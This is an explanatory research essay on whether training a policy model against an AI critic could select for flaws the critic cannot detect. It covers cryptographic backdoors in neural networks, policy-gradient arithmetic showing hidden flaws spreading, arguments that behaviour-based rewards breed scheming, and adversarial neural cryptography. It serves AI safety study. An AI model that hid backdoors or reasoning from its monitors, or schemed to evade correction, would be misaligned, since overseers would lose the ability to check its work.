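# Whether gradient-based training could discover cryptographic concealment on its own

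## What would it mean for training to discover cryptographic concealment?

One way to train an AI system on work too laborious for people to check is to have a second AI system check it. The first model writes a program, a proof or an answer, the second searches it for mistakes, and the first model's reward depends on what the search finds. A mistake that the checker misses doesn't lower the reward. A better checker won't always solve this problem, because cryptographers can use secret keys and a good deal of mathematics to deliberately build mistakes that no feasible amount of searching will find. Researchers disagree about whether training could produce such mistakes without anyone designing them, and the answer depends partly on which mistakes qualify and what counts as designing them.

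### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, and the critic is the model that checks its work. Suppose the policy writes programs, the critic looks for bugs, and the current task is to write a login function that takes a username and password and returns whether to let the user in. The policy receives the task description $x$ and produces a program $y$. The critic reads both, may run the program on inputs it chooses, and either reports a bug or reports none. A scoring rule then assigns a numerical reward $R(x,y)$, which might be 1 if the program passes its ordinary tests and the critic reports no bug, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make programs with high reward more likely, and the next round starts. Some developers keep the critic fixed, while others train it alongside the policy.

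A flaw is a defect in an output that would lower the reward if the critic found it. An example is a login function that accepts the password "swordfish" for every account.

The adjustment of the weights rests on gradient descent. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights and $L(\theta)$ for the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. Each step sets

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta).$$

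The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises, and the step moves each weight a little way downhill, with $\eta$ setting how far. This works directly when the trainer has correct answers to compare against. A critic's verdict is less convenient, because nobody can differentiate "the critic found a bug" with respect to the text of a program. The usual remedy is the policy gradient. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy produces program $y$ on task $x$, and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward. Then

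$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big],$$

and training moves uphill along it. In words: sample many programs, and for each one nudge the weights in the direction that makes that program more probable, in proportion to its reward. (In practice trainers usually subtract the average reward first, so that below-average programs become less probable.)

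The formula has two consequences. First, the critic affects the update only through the number $R$, so a program whose flaw the critic missed is reinforced as strongly as a flawless program with the same score. Whether this amounts to selection for concealment needs further argument. Second, training can reinforce only what the policy already produces occasionally. An elaborate hiding place must appear in a sampled program, or develop from cruder versions that earned reward themselves, before the update can favour it.

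### How hard the flaw is to find

A critic can miss a flaw for very different reasons. Suppose the login function calls a helper 600 lines away that treats an empty password as a match. One critic overlooks this, but another of the same size with slightly different training catches it. Now suppose instead that the function misbehaves only on passwords that solve a puzzle, and any method of solving it takes about a trillion steps. No critic with a budget of a billion steps will produce a bad password, however well it is trained, but a critic with a few thousand times that budget will. Cryptographic concealment requires much more than either example, because every efficient critic, including those nobody has built yet, must have only a negligible probability of finding the flaw.

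"Efficient" and "negligible" are defined here relative to a security parameter $n$, roughly the length of the secret in bits. An algorithm, which may use random numbers, is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. A probability $\varepsilon(n)$ is negligible if it eventually falls below $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{10}$ is not. This definition accounts for repeated attempts. A critic that succeeds with probability $1/n^{10}$ on each independent attempt can make $n^{10}$ attempts and still be efficient, whereas a negligible chance of success stays negligible after any polynomial number of attempts.

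The basic tool is the one-way function, a function $f$ that is easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since recovering the primes from the product seems hard for ordinary computers. To hide a flaw with such a function, a programmer picks a secret $s$, computes $c = f(s)$, and adds a line to the login code that lets the user in if $f(\text{password}) = c$. Even after reading that line, the critic cannot produce a password that works. The secret $s$ is a key, meaning information that makes an otherwise infeasible search easy.

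A pseudorandom function is a keyed function $F_k$ that no efficient observer without the key can distinguish from a truly random function, even after querying it on inputs the observer chooses. Cryptographers can build one from any one-way function. A program could use one to misbehave on scattered inputs with no pattern that testing could detect. But the program has to contain $k$ in some form to evaluate $F_k$, so a critic that reads the source code may find the key. The login example avoids this problem because its code contains only $c$.

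A critic might penalize the unusual line without finding $s$. Whether that helps depends on whether harmless programs contain similar lines. Suppose $f$ stretches $n$-bit secrets into $2n$-bit outputs that no efficient algorithm can tell from random strings. At most a fraction $2^{-n}$ of all $2n$-bit strings are outputs of $f$, so a randomly chosen constant $c$ almost certainly has no secret that produces it. No efficient critic can tell this harmless constant from one that does have a secret. The critic can therefore reject or accept all programs with such a line, but it can't separate those with a secret from those without.

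These definitions concern growing families of problems, so they are awkward to apply to a particular trained model. For any single flawed program, there is a tiny critic with the bad password already written into it, so the claim has to be about the programs that a training procedure tends to produce as $n$ grows. The definitions also mean that no experiment can establish cryptographic concealment. The failure of a hundred varied critics is decent evidence that similar critics would fail too, but covering every efficient critic requires a reduction, a proof that any critic able to find the flaw would also solve some problem that cryptographers have good reason to think infeasible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that without such proofs, work on hiding and detection tends to become a cat-and-mouse game of competing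 claims.

### Flaws in outputs and hidden rules in weights

Most of the existing proofs concern the related problem of finding a hidden rule, stored in a model's weights, that determines when the model misbehaves. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. The experimenters trained a small language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. They also mixed in examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and reward agreement with the user's wrong suggestion. The resulting model gets about 88% of ordinary answers right, but when the phrase appears, it agrees with the user nearly every time. Someone who could only ask the model questions would have to guess the phrase, but the paper reports that it can be read from the weights.

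The critic in the login example reads a finished program and normally never sees the policy's weights, so the question about training against a critic is about outputs. The program is also defective for anyone who runs it, whatever the policy does next, whereas a hidden rule matters only when a later input meets its condition.

Results about weights are still relevant here because a neural network is itself a program. If someone can hide a rule in a network from every efficient inspector, then programs exist that hide flaws from every efficient critic. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Michael Kim, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, says the hidden mechanism in one of its constructions could be a bit of Python attached to the network, which is already close to the login function. The comparison with honest work carries over less easily, because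 a proof that a tampered network looks like an honestly trained one does not establish whether a tampered login function looks like an honest one.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect

The 2022 paper describes a client, such as a bank, that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The dishonest firm runs a procedure that returns a classifier and a key. With the key, the firm can flip the decision on any application by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one with more than negligible advantage. This is called black-box undetectability when the algorithm can only query the classifier, and white-box undetectability when it has all the classifier's weights.

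Before their main construction, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simpler backdoor. They split the input into $n$ groups of coordinates, and the backdoor activates only if the parity of every group (whether its number of ones is odd or even) matches a secret pattern. If the pattern is chosen at random, any given input activates the backdoor with probability $2^{-n}$, so for large $n$, testing is very unlikely to reveal it. But the pattern is stored in the network, where anyone who inspects the network can easily find it.

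Their black-box construction replaces the pattern with a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The tampered model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model produces the output that the input specifies; otherwise it behaves like the original. This works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. An inspector with the weights may well notice the signature check, but cannot find an input on which the two models differ without the secret key. A program with the same kind of flaw might make a critic suspicious, but the critic could never demonstrate the flaw.

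The white-box result is stronger but applies only to random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values while training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with those random weights, drawing them from a distribution that looks like the usual bell-shaped one except for a striped pattern along one secret direction. Adding that direction to an input flips the network's answer. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain worst-case problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), so if those problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can detect the tampering, even given the weights and the training data.

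This kind of backdoor has limits. Anyone who sees an original input beside its altered version can subtract one from the other and recover the key. The key also gives its holder less power than it seems to. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation that someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs even stronger than those it provides, so anyone can exploit the vulnerability even though the tampering stays hidden.

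Three papers in 2026 extended these ideas to deep networks, with guarantees of different strength. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add small perturbations to the final layers of a trained image classifier along secret sparse directions (directions with few non-zero coordinates), then cover them with random noise. Detecting the perturbations is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the problem of deciding whether random data vary slightly more along some unknown sparse direction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time and reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The proof shows that an inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network widens, which is a weaker guarantee than negligible advantage.

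It also compares the tampered network with a noised copy of the clean one, not with the clean one itself. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that no ordinary training run produces such noised weights. Choudhary and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that the noised copy provably gives the same classifications as the original, so any sound detector has to pass it. This seems right for a detector meant to find backdoors, but it is less persuasive for an auditor who only wants to know whether someone has changed the weights.

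Eggen and colleagues' own method strengthens a direction the network has already learned for separating two classes of image. In one of their tests, the trigger made the network classify ships as trucks 33% of the time before any tampering and 93% after it. They argue that every trained network contains usable channels and that an attacker only has to find them. Their work is therefore closer than the others to describing a flaw nobody designed, but its guarantee is weaker. They offer a conjecture rather than a proof, and they grant that a strong inspector could also estimate the direction.

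The most general proof is that of Bogdanov and colleagues. It covers deep networks under three conditions: the first layer is a compressing matrix $\mathbf{A}$ of random numbers ($m$ rows, $n$ columns, $m$ much smaller than $n$) that training leaves alone; the later layers neither shrink nor stretch distances too much; and the inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range. The trainer first picks a secret vector $\mathbf{z}$ with entries $\pm 1$ and then samples $\mathbf{A}$ so that $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{z}$ is almost zero. Because the first layer only multiplies by $\mathbf{A}$, adding $\mathbf{z}$ to any input shifts that layer's result by $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{z}$, which is next to nothing. The network therefore gives nearly the same output on two inputs that differ everywhere, a so-called collision. Without $\mathbf{z}$, an efficient algorithm finds a comparable collision only with negligible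 probability, assuming that worst-case lattice problems are hard. In a small test with 100 columns and 10 rows, the length of $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{z}$ was about $10^{-10}$ for the planted vector, and the best of three search algorithms got down to 0.03. (The planting in that test was more extreme than the undetectability theorem allows.)

The result distinguishes detecting the tampering from finding the flaw. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$ in telling a tampered network from an honest one. That advantage is small but not negligible, and a simple, efficient test nearly achieves it. Finding a collision is cryptographically hard, which is what matters for a critic whose job is to exhibit the bug.

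Several of these guarantees depend on lattice problems being hard to solve. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a new quantum attack on some of these problems. The attack exploits the extra algebraic structure of particular lattices, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices, which these backdoors rely on, and CIRG considers the findings evidence for the security of mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices.

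### What "on its own" could mean

In all of these constructions, a person chose the key and placed the flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues' trainer generates the signing key or the secret direction, Choudhary and colleagues draw their sparse directions at random, Eggen and colleagues compute theirs from a class boundary, and Bogdanov and colleagues pick $\mathbf{z}$ before the matrix exists. Learning does not hide the flaws either. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that existing cryptographic backdoors get into a model through the randomness of training, through direct edits to the weights, or because the attacker chose the function, and not through labelled examples. The constructions therefore prove that well-hidden flaws exist and are easy to make for someone who knows how, but they provide no evidence that gradient descent would make one.

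As a partial exception, Bogdanov and colleagues note that honestly trained networks of their type also contain collisions that no efficient algorithm can find. Nobody planted these collisions or knows where they are. But the hardness of finding them comes from the frozen random matrix, which training never changes, so gradient descent did not create it.

Without a designer, "on its own" could mean several things, which people tend to conflate. The weakest reading is that no person picked the key or asked for the flaw. A language model that has read cryptography textbooks could meet this condition. During training against a critic, it might write a login function with a backdoor of the $f(\text{password}) = c$ kind, receive the reward because the critic found no working password, and then write more of them. Training would then have discovered that a known technique is rewarded, which is a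 much smaller achievement than inventing the technique.

A stricter reading also rules out prior knowledge. The policy has never seen a hash function, a signature scheme or a discussion of either, so the updates have to build something equivalent from partial successes. Theorems about what gradient descent cannot learn, such as those on parities, are most relevant to this version.

Whether the policy intends to conceal its flaws is a separate question. It might produce concealed flaws because its internal reasoning is directed at getting something past the critic, or because earlier programs with similar features happened to score well, without the policy representing the critic at all. The difference matters a great deal for how the policy will behave elsewhere, but much less for the critic reading the login function, whose chance of finding the bad password depends on the program and the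 process that generated it. Unintended flaws do raise a puzzle that designed backdoors don't, because someone always holds the key to a designed backdoor. If the policy has no secret and no plan, it is unclear what would make its flaws harder for the critic to find than they were for training to produce.

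## Does rewarding undetected flaws select for concealment?

The reward itself could select for concealment. Suppose the policy sometimes writes a login function with a master password. In one version, the password sits in plain view near the top of the file, and the critic reports it four times out of five. In the other, two helper functions each hold half of the password, and the critic reports it one time out of five. If a pass earns 1 and a report earns 0, the plain version earns 0.2 on average and the split version 0.8. Both are equally bad for whoever runs the program, but the policy gradient responds only to the reward, so on average the split version becomes more common relative to the plain one. After enough rounds, nearly all the master passwords the policy still writes are of the kind this critic usually misses.

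This is selection in the biologist's sense. Birds eat the moths they can see, so camouflaged moths spread without any moth wanting to hide. But it follows only that programs with undetected flaws gain on programs with detected ones. It doesn't follow that flawed programs gain on sound ones, or that the flaws are hidden from any critic except the one used in training, and most of the disagreement is about those two claims. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an early version of the argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect. How much concealment results depends on how the selection pressure divides between the two.

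### What proponents conclude from it

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Steven Byrnes (2025) applies the argument to any reward that depends only on a system's visible behaviour. In practice, such a reward penalises getting caught lying rather than lying itself. Because no overseer catches every lie, the rewards are consistent with the rule "don't lie unless you can get away with it" but not with "don't lie", so Byrnes expects training to settle on the first rule. He concludes that such systems will scheme, meaning they will feign docility while looking for chances to do serious harm. He mainly has in mind a future kind of AI that learns the way brains do, but he thinks the argument will also apply to language models if reinforcement learning comes to supply most of their competence.

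Byrnes also describes a smooth slope from trivial lapses, such as not mentioning something borderline, to deliberately covering one's tracks. After a commenter objected, he kept the passage but granted that it wasn't decisive. The slope matters more for cryptographic concealment than for his own conclusion, because hiding a flaw from every efficient critic is far from anything an untrained policy writes.

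Pfau and Irving's *Unexploitable search* (2025) starts from tasks whose reward leaves many solutions open. For example, thousands of login functions would pass every test, and a misaligned AI could pick one that also makes a later break-in easier. It could also give sound research advice that never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. In these cases the reward neither favours nor penalizes the harmful solution, so something else, such as an aim the model picked up earlier, has to lead the model to choose it.

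Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) argues that when developers see misbehaviour and build training environments that penalize it, they could produce a model that still seeks reward but tries harder to avoid the penalty. He thinks the evidence of the last few years has made this look more likely, and that no way of training on behaviour can penalize the tendency itself. This seems right as far as it goes, since a model that reliably escapes the penalty behaves, whenever it is observed, like one that has stopped misbehaving. He puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20 to 30%.

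### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps with the question of how the pressure divides. Sort the login functions that the policy might write into kinds. Let $w_i(0)$ be the starting share of kind $i$ and $r_i$ its average reward, and suppose that after $t$ units of training the shares are

$$w_i(t) = \frac{w_i(0)\, e^{r_i t}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\, e^{r_j t}}.$$

Here $t$ is the step size times the number of steps, so 100 units could be 10,000 steps of size 0.01. This rule is called multiplicative weights. According to *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), the natural policy gradient, a variant of the policy gradient, follows exactly this rule when every possible output has its own adjustable score. Trainers also commonly penalize a model for departing from the starting model. When that penalty has strength $1/t$, the same formula gives the best policy, as in Foster, Mhammedi and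 Rohatgi's *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025).

Sound programs earn 0.7 on average, because they sometimes fail a test or set off a false alarm. Flaw A is the master password in plain view. The critic usually catches it, so programs with this flaw earn 0.2. Flaw B lets the user in whenever the password check crashes. Programs with this flaw earn 0.8, because they pass some tests that sound programs fail and the critic rarely notices the flaw. The policy starts with 90% sound programs, 9.9% with flaw A and 0.1% with flaw B.

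| Units of training | Sound | Flaw A | Flaw B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.07% | 0.3% | 0.70 |
| 50 | 86% | about 0 | 14% | 0.71 |
| 70 | 45% | about 0 | 55% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 4% | about 0 | 96% | 0.80 |

Training looks successful for the first 10 units, by which point the critic has nearly eliminated flaw A and sound work has peaked. Sound work then declines while the average reward keeps rising, so anyone watching only the reward would see steady improvement.

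The critic's accuracy at the start is also a poor guide to the outcome of training. At first it passes 70% of sound programs and only 21% of flawed ones. By the end the unchanged critic passes about 80% of flawed programs, because the ones that remain are the ones it misses. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler model in which all bad work has the same chance of passing. The outcome in that model depends on $J$, the pass rate of good work minus the pass rate of bad work. Bad work dies out if $J$ is positive and takes over if it is negative. The paper also reports training a small language model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards. The model's accuracy improved when $J$ was positive and deteriorated when it was negative. In the login example, $J$ starts at +0.49 for flawed programs as a group, but for flaw B alone it is −0.1 throughout.

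The timetable shouldn't be taken literally. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that plain gradient ascent multiplies the change in each output's score by that output's current share. The rule above omits this factor. With a share of 0.1%, flaw B would at first grow about a thousand times more slowly under plain gradient ascent.

### Flaws that the policy never samples

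Now add flaw C, the backdoor from the earlier login example, which opens for any password with $f(\text{password}) = c$. No efficient critic can produce a working password, so let C earn 1. Suppose also that the policy has no knowledge of one-way functions and writes C with probability $2^{-128}$, the chance of guessing a 128-bit key at the first attempt. In the equation, C still grows faster than anything else. It overtakes B when $2^{-128} e^{t} = 0.001\, e^{0.8t}$, which gives

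$$t = 5\,(128 \ln 2 - \ln 1000) \approx 410.$$

Actual training works from samples, so it can reinforce only the flaws that the policy happens to write. Flaw B appears in about one of every thousand programs, so training soon has examples of it to reinforce. Flaw C is expected only about once in $3 \times 10^{38}$ programs, so a run that samples a trillion programs has a chance of about $3 \times 10^{-27}$ of ever drawing it. The equation averages over all possible samples, and C's growth in that average comes from draws that never happen in practice.

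A better training algorithm doesn't obviously help. Foster and colleagues study learners that can only sample responses from a model, and measure how many times more probable a response is under the target policy than under the starting model. In the worst case, the number of samples has to grow with the largest such factor, unless the penalty for departing from the starting model is strong enough to set a lower cap. For a policy that writes C half the time, the factor is $2^{127}$. Clever exploration can reduce the number of verdicts the learner needs from the critic, but not the amount of computation. Existing models show some sign of this limit too. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) think that many current models don't learn some ways of cheating that selection would in theory favour, because they never tried them during training.

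C might still arrive by a gradual route. The equation gives every kind of program a separate score, but all of a network's outputs depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one program also makes similar ones more probable. Selection could climb a chain of programs from B to C if each were a little better hidden than the one before and common enough to turn up once its predecessor had spread. This is the slope that Byrnes described, and a one-way function looks like a bad place to find one, since half of a one-way function may hide nothing at all. Whether that impression is correct depends on what gradient descent can learn. (A model that has read cryptography textbooks would also start with a share of C far above $2^{-128}$.)

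### Once the policy beats the present critic

Even if the policy could sample any program, training against a fixed critic would not push it towards C in particular. Suppose the critic passes any code with the comment "approved by the security team". Call a program that exploits this flaw D. It earns 1, as C does, and the policy initially writes it once in a million programs. In the equation, D makes up about 98% of the output after 60 units. Because C and D earn the same reward, the ratio between them never changes, and D remains about $3 \times 10^{32}$ times as common as C throughout training.

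This happens because training responds only to differences in reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the length of the gradient on a given task is at most

$$6\, L\, \gamma\, \sigma^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network is to its weights, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's own outputs. If nearly everything the policy writes earns the same reward, the gradient nearly vanishes, whether that reward is high or low. A policy that always gets past the critic is in this position, and so is a policy that fails every time because it never samples anything better. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes the same effect in GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares each answer with a group of others on the same task. Groups in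 which every answer earns the same reward contribute nothing.

Training against a fixed critic selects for flaws that the critic misses, and the selection stops there because hiding them from other critics earns no extra reward.

### What retraining the critic changes

Developers can respond by training the critic on the flaws it missed. Rewards then vary over time, and the exponent $r_i t$ becomes $\int_0^t r_i(s)\,ds$, the total reward that a kind of program has accumulated against every critic so far. The first version of the example has only sound work and flaws A and B. If retraining the critic after 100 units cuts B's average reward from 0.8 to 0.1, sound work overtakes B about 5 units after the retraining, and B falls below 1% about 13 units after it.

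Ordinary training may recover more slowly. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and Omidshafiei, 2019) found that the standard policy gradient can perform poorly even when rewards change in mild ways, while a version closer to multiplicative weights adapts quickly. A policy that writes B 96% of the time rarely writes anything else, so it raises the alternatives' scores slowly, for the same reason that B grew slowly at first.

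Repeatedly retraining the critic also has a drawback, because it gives a lasting advantage to flaws that are hard for critics in general to detect, provided the policy ever samples one. A fixed critic can't give them this advantage. With retraining, flaw D earns 1 only until the developers fix the blind spot, whereas C would keep earning 1 against every efficient critic they could train.

*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how such a contest could end with a flaw still hidden. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real data, much like a policy and a retrained critic. The paper assumes that a simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists, in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. It then constructs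 a small GAN generator whose data are far from the real data, although no discriminator in a broad class of polynomial-size networks can tell the two apart. This holds even when another generator could reproduce the real data perfectly, so the contest does not favor the accurate generator over the flawed one. But the flawed generator was built by hand from a known cryptographic design, so the theorem proves that such a generator exists and leaves open whether training would ever reach it.

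A retrained critic also needs new information. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the complete record of training against a fixed checker, including every task, output, verdict and gradient, looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. No method that uses the record alone can therefore detect the errors. Audits that reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct can help, if the correction based on them outweighs the checker's reward. For a login function, a better critic can often do the auditing itself, because finding an incorrect password that the function accepts proves there is a bug. Flaw C is an exception, because no efficient critic can find such a password.

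Christiano wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter alongside the system in training. Byrnes grants that AI assistants might keep a comparably powerful model from sliding very far, but says imperfect assistants would still sometimes reward undetected violations. A commenter replied that the assistants only have to be good enough that the model can't systematically exploit them. By the arithmetic above, the commenter is right about outputs, because flaws can occasionally go undetected as long as every kind that the policy samples earns less on average than sound work. Byrnes answers that his claim is about what the model would want to do if it were sure of getting away with it, and he thinks a few successes are enough to teach it that.

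### Making the policy choose at random

Pfau and Irving propose removing the policy's freedom to choose among equally good solutions. In their game, Bob secretly picks a test that labels some outputs evil, and Alice then does the task without seeing the test. She wins if the test doesn't label her output evil. If it does, Bob wins provided he can produce an output that passes the same test and scores about as well. Alice's best defence is to spread her outputs widely, and if both players have unlimited computing power, she ends up choosing uniformly among all high-scoring outputs. Pfau and Irving also assume that near every bad output there is a good one with similar visible reward, such as the same program without its subtle flaw. Under these conditions, at least half of Alice's outputs are good.

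Half is a weak guarantee for a login function, and they present it as a modest first goal. One commenter objected that Bob could invert a test for evil and so push a harmless Alice into doing evil half the time. The reply was that good solutions should greatly outnumber bad ones, so an Alice who spreads her outputs would almost always be good. The commenter preferred to penalize departures from what a human would have written, but this would tie the system to human ability.

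Flaw C tests this idea well. As the earlier example showed, a constant $c$ chosen uniformly at random almost certainly has no password behind it, so if Alice chose $c$ that way, the backdoor would almost never work and nobody would have to recognize it. But a Bob with limited computing power can't make her choose at random, because she can generate secrets $s$ from a key and use the constants $f(s)$, which no efficient test can tell from random ones. Pfau and Irving say they are unsure whether the game still works under computational limits. This case suggests that it doesn't when Alice already knows cryptography.

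### When sound work wins

Flaw B wins in the example because it earns 0.8 and sound work earns 0.7. If sound work earned 0.85, B would die out, even with a critic no better at finding it. Training alone could raise the reward for sound work that much, since a policy that gets better at writing login functions fails fewer tests. The example leaves this out by holding the reward for sound work at 0.7.

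A hidden flaw also has to give the policy some advantage. C gets past the critic, but so does the same program without the backdoor, and the backdoor doesn't help pass the tests. If both versions earn 1, the equation leaves their ratio unchanged. B is different because it lets the policy skip handling crashes properly. This suggests that the danger is greatest on hard tasks, where honest attempts often fail and a shortcut helps a lot.

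In a real network, equal rewards don't guarantee that the ratio stays put. Moya and colleagues assume a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and show that the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones grows exactly when

$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)^{\top}(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

Each $\bar{s}$ is the direction in which the weights would move to make a group of answers more probable. The groups are accepted errors ($H$), correct answers ($G$) and rejected answers ($N$), and $q$ is the share of errors among accepted answers. The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The last term is never negative, but it is tiny while errors are rare. A rare flaw therefore spreads only if the first term is positive or very close to zero,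 and shrinks if that term is clearly negative.

The policy's initial habits also matter. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that if early penalties teach a model to avoid a crude hack, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. They also think habits from pretraining can preserve the intended behaviour even when the reward slightly favours something else. Byrnes doubts that a preference for simple rules will preserve it, because existing systems already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. But a system that plays Pac-Man sees blue ghosts often, while a policy that never samples flaw C has no comparable chance to learn that it is rewarded.

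## What have networks trained against a critic learned to hide?

Several groups have trained networks against a critic and then examined what the networks hid and how well. The strongest concealment any network learned was an unbreakable cipher, but the experimenters supplied the secret key, and its security doesn't depend on any computation being hard. Networks without a key also learned to hide information, in one case without the experimenters intending it, but a new critic, a larger model or an ordinary image filter could find what they had hidden.

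### Encryption with a shared key

In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained three small networks called Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice receives a random message and a new random key for each message, both $N$ bits long, and produces a ciphertext of $N$ numbers. Bob receives the ciphertext and the key and tries to reconstruct the message. Eve, the critic, tries to reconstruct the message from the ciphertext alone. The experiments used $N$ = 16, 32 and 64.

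Eve's loss is its error $E_{\text{Eve}}$, roughly the number of message bits it gets wrong. Alice and Bob train together to minimize

$$L_{AB} = E_{\text{Bob}} + \left(\frac{N/2 - E_{\text{Eve}}}{N/2}\right)^2.$$

The second term is smallest when Eve gets half the bits wrong, as it would by guessing. Rewarding Alice and Bob for making Eve wrong about every bit would backfire, because Eve could then flip all its answers and get every bit right. Training alternates between one batch of examples for Alice and Bob and two for Eve, to give Eve a slight edge.

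Learning to hide is easier here than in the login example, because all three networks are differentiable. The gradient shows how each of Alice's weights affects Eve's error, while a policy that writes programs gets only a score.

In one successful run with 16-bit messages, Eve's accuracy at first improved along with Bob's. Around step 10,000 Alice and Bob began to conceal the messages from Eve, and by about step 15,000 they had essentially met their training objectives. Abadi and Andersen then froze Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch for each pair, for up to 250,000 steps. Six of the twenty pairs had already failed in the original training. In the other fourteen, Bob's error was at most about 0.05 bits, and the original Eve got more than 7.3 of the 16 bits wrong, close to the 8 expected from guessing. The best new Eve for each of these pairs did better, getting 4.67 to 6.97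 bits wrong, with a mean of 6.1. Ten of the twenty pairs met the experimenters' standard for success, which required the best new Eve to get at least 6 bits wrong.

The drop in Eve's errors from above 7.3 bits to 6.1 suggests that some of the hiding worked only against the particular Eve that Alice and Bob had trained with, as the selection argument predicts. The hiding that remained was far from cryptographic concealment. An Eve that gets 6.1 bits wrong still guesses about 62% of the bits correctly. If it were right 62% of the time on every bit, independently for each key, and Alice sent the same message under 101 different keys, a majority vote over Eve's guesses would recover each bit with about 99% probability.

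Sharing a key also means the task doesn't require a hard problem. The one-time pad is a cipher that flips each message bit whose matching key bit is 1. If the key is random and never reused, every possible ciphertext is equally likely whatever the message was, so even unlimited computing power doesn't help Eve. Learning this cipher would therefore not be evidence that training can find a one-way function.

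Abadi and Andersen also tried public-key encryption, in which Alice encrypts with a key that everybody can see and only Bob holds the secret behind it. They added a fourth network to compute the public key from Bob's secret, and trained it along with the others. In most runs, a retrained Eve could read the messages nearly as well as Bob. In one run, five retrained Eves all failed, but after Alice and Bob trained further, Eve could decrypt the messages again. Abadi and Andersen think accidental obscurity is the most likely explanation for that run, since their networks were too limited to learn general versions of much of the arithmetic behind real public-key systems. They could not rule out that the networks had found something harder to invert.

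### What the learned ciphers turned out to be

Abadi and Andersen did not work out which cipher their networks had learned. They could tell it wasn't a plain one-time pad, because changing a single key bit strongly affected three to six of the 16 numbers in the ciphertext. *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with a network simple enough that the cipher could be read from its weights. The network turns each bit into an angle, 0 for a zero and $\pi$ for a one, adds the angles with learned weights, and converts the sums back into numbers between 0 and 1. Since two angles of $\pi$ make a full circle, whole-number weights make each output the parity of some set of message and key bits. After training, the experimenters rounded the weights to whole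 numbers and read off the cipher.

Without Eve, ten runs at each message length learned to communicate, but none learned a secure cipher. One of the resulting networks did not use the key. The table gives the results with Eve, out of twenty runs at each length. "Original Eve" is trained to reconstruct the message, as in Abadi and Andersen's work, and "stronger Eve" is trained on a task described below.

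| Message length | Original Eve: Bob reads messages | Original Eve: one-time pad | Stronger Eve: Bob reads messages | Stronger Eve: one-time pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 20 | 2 | 19 | 19 |
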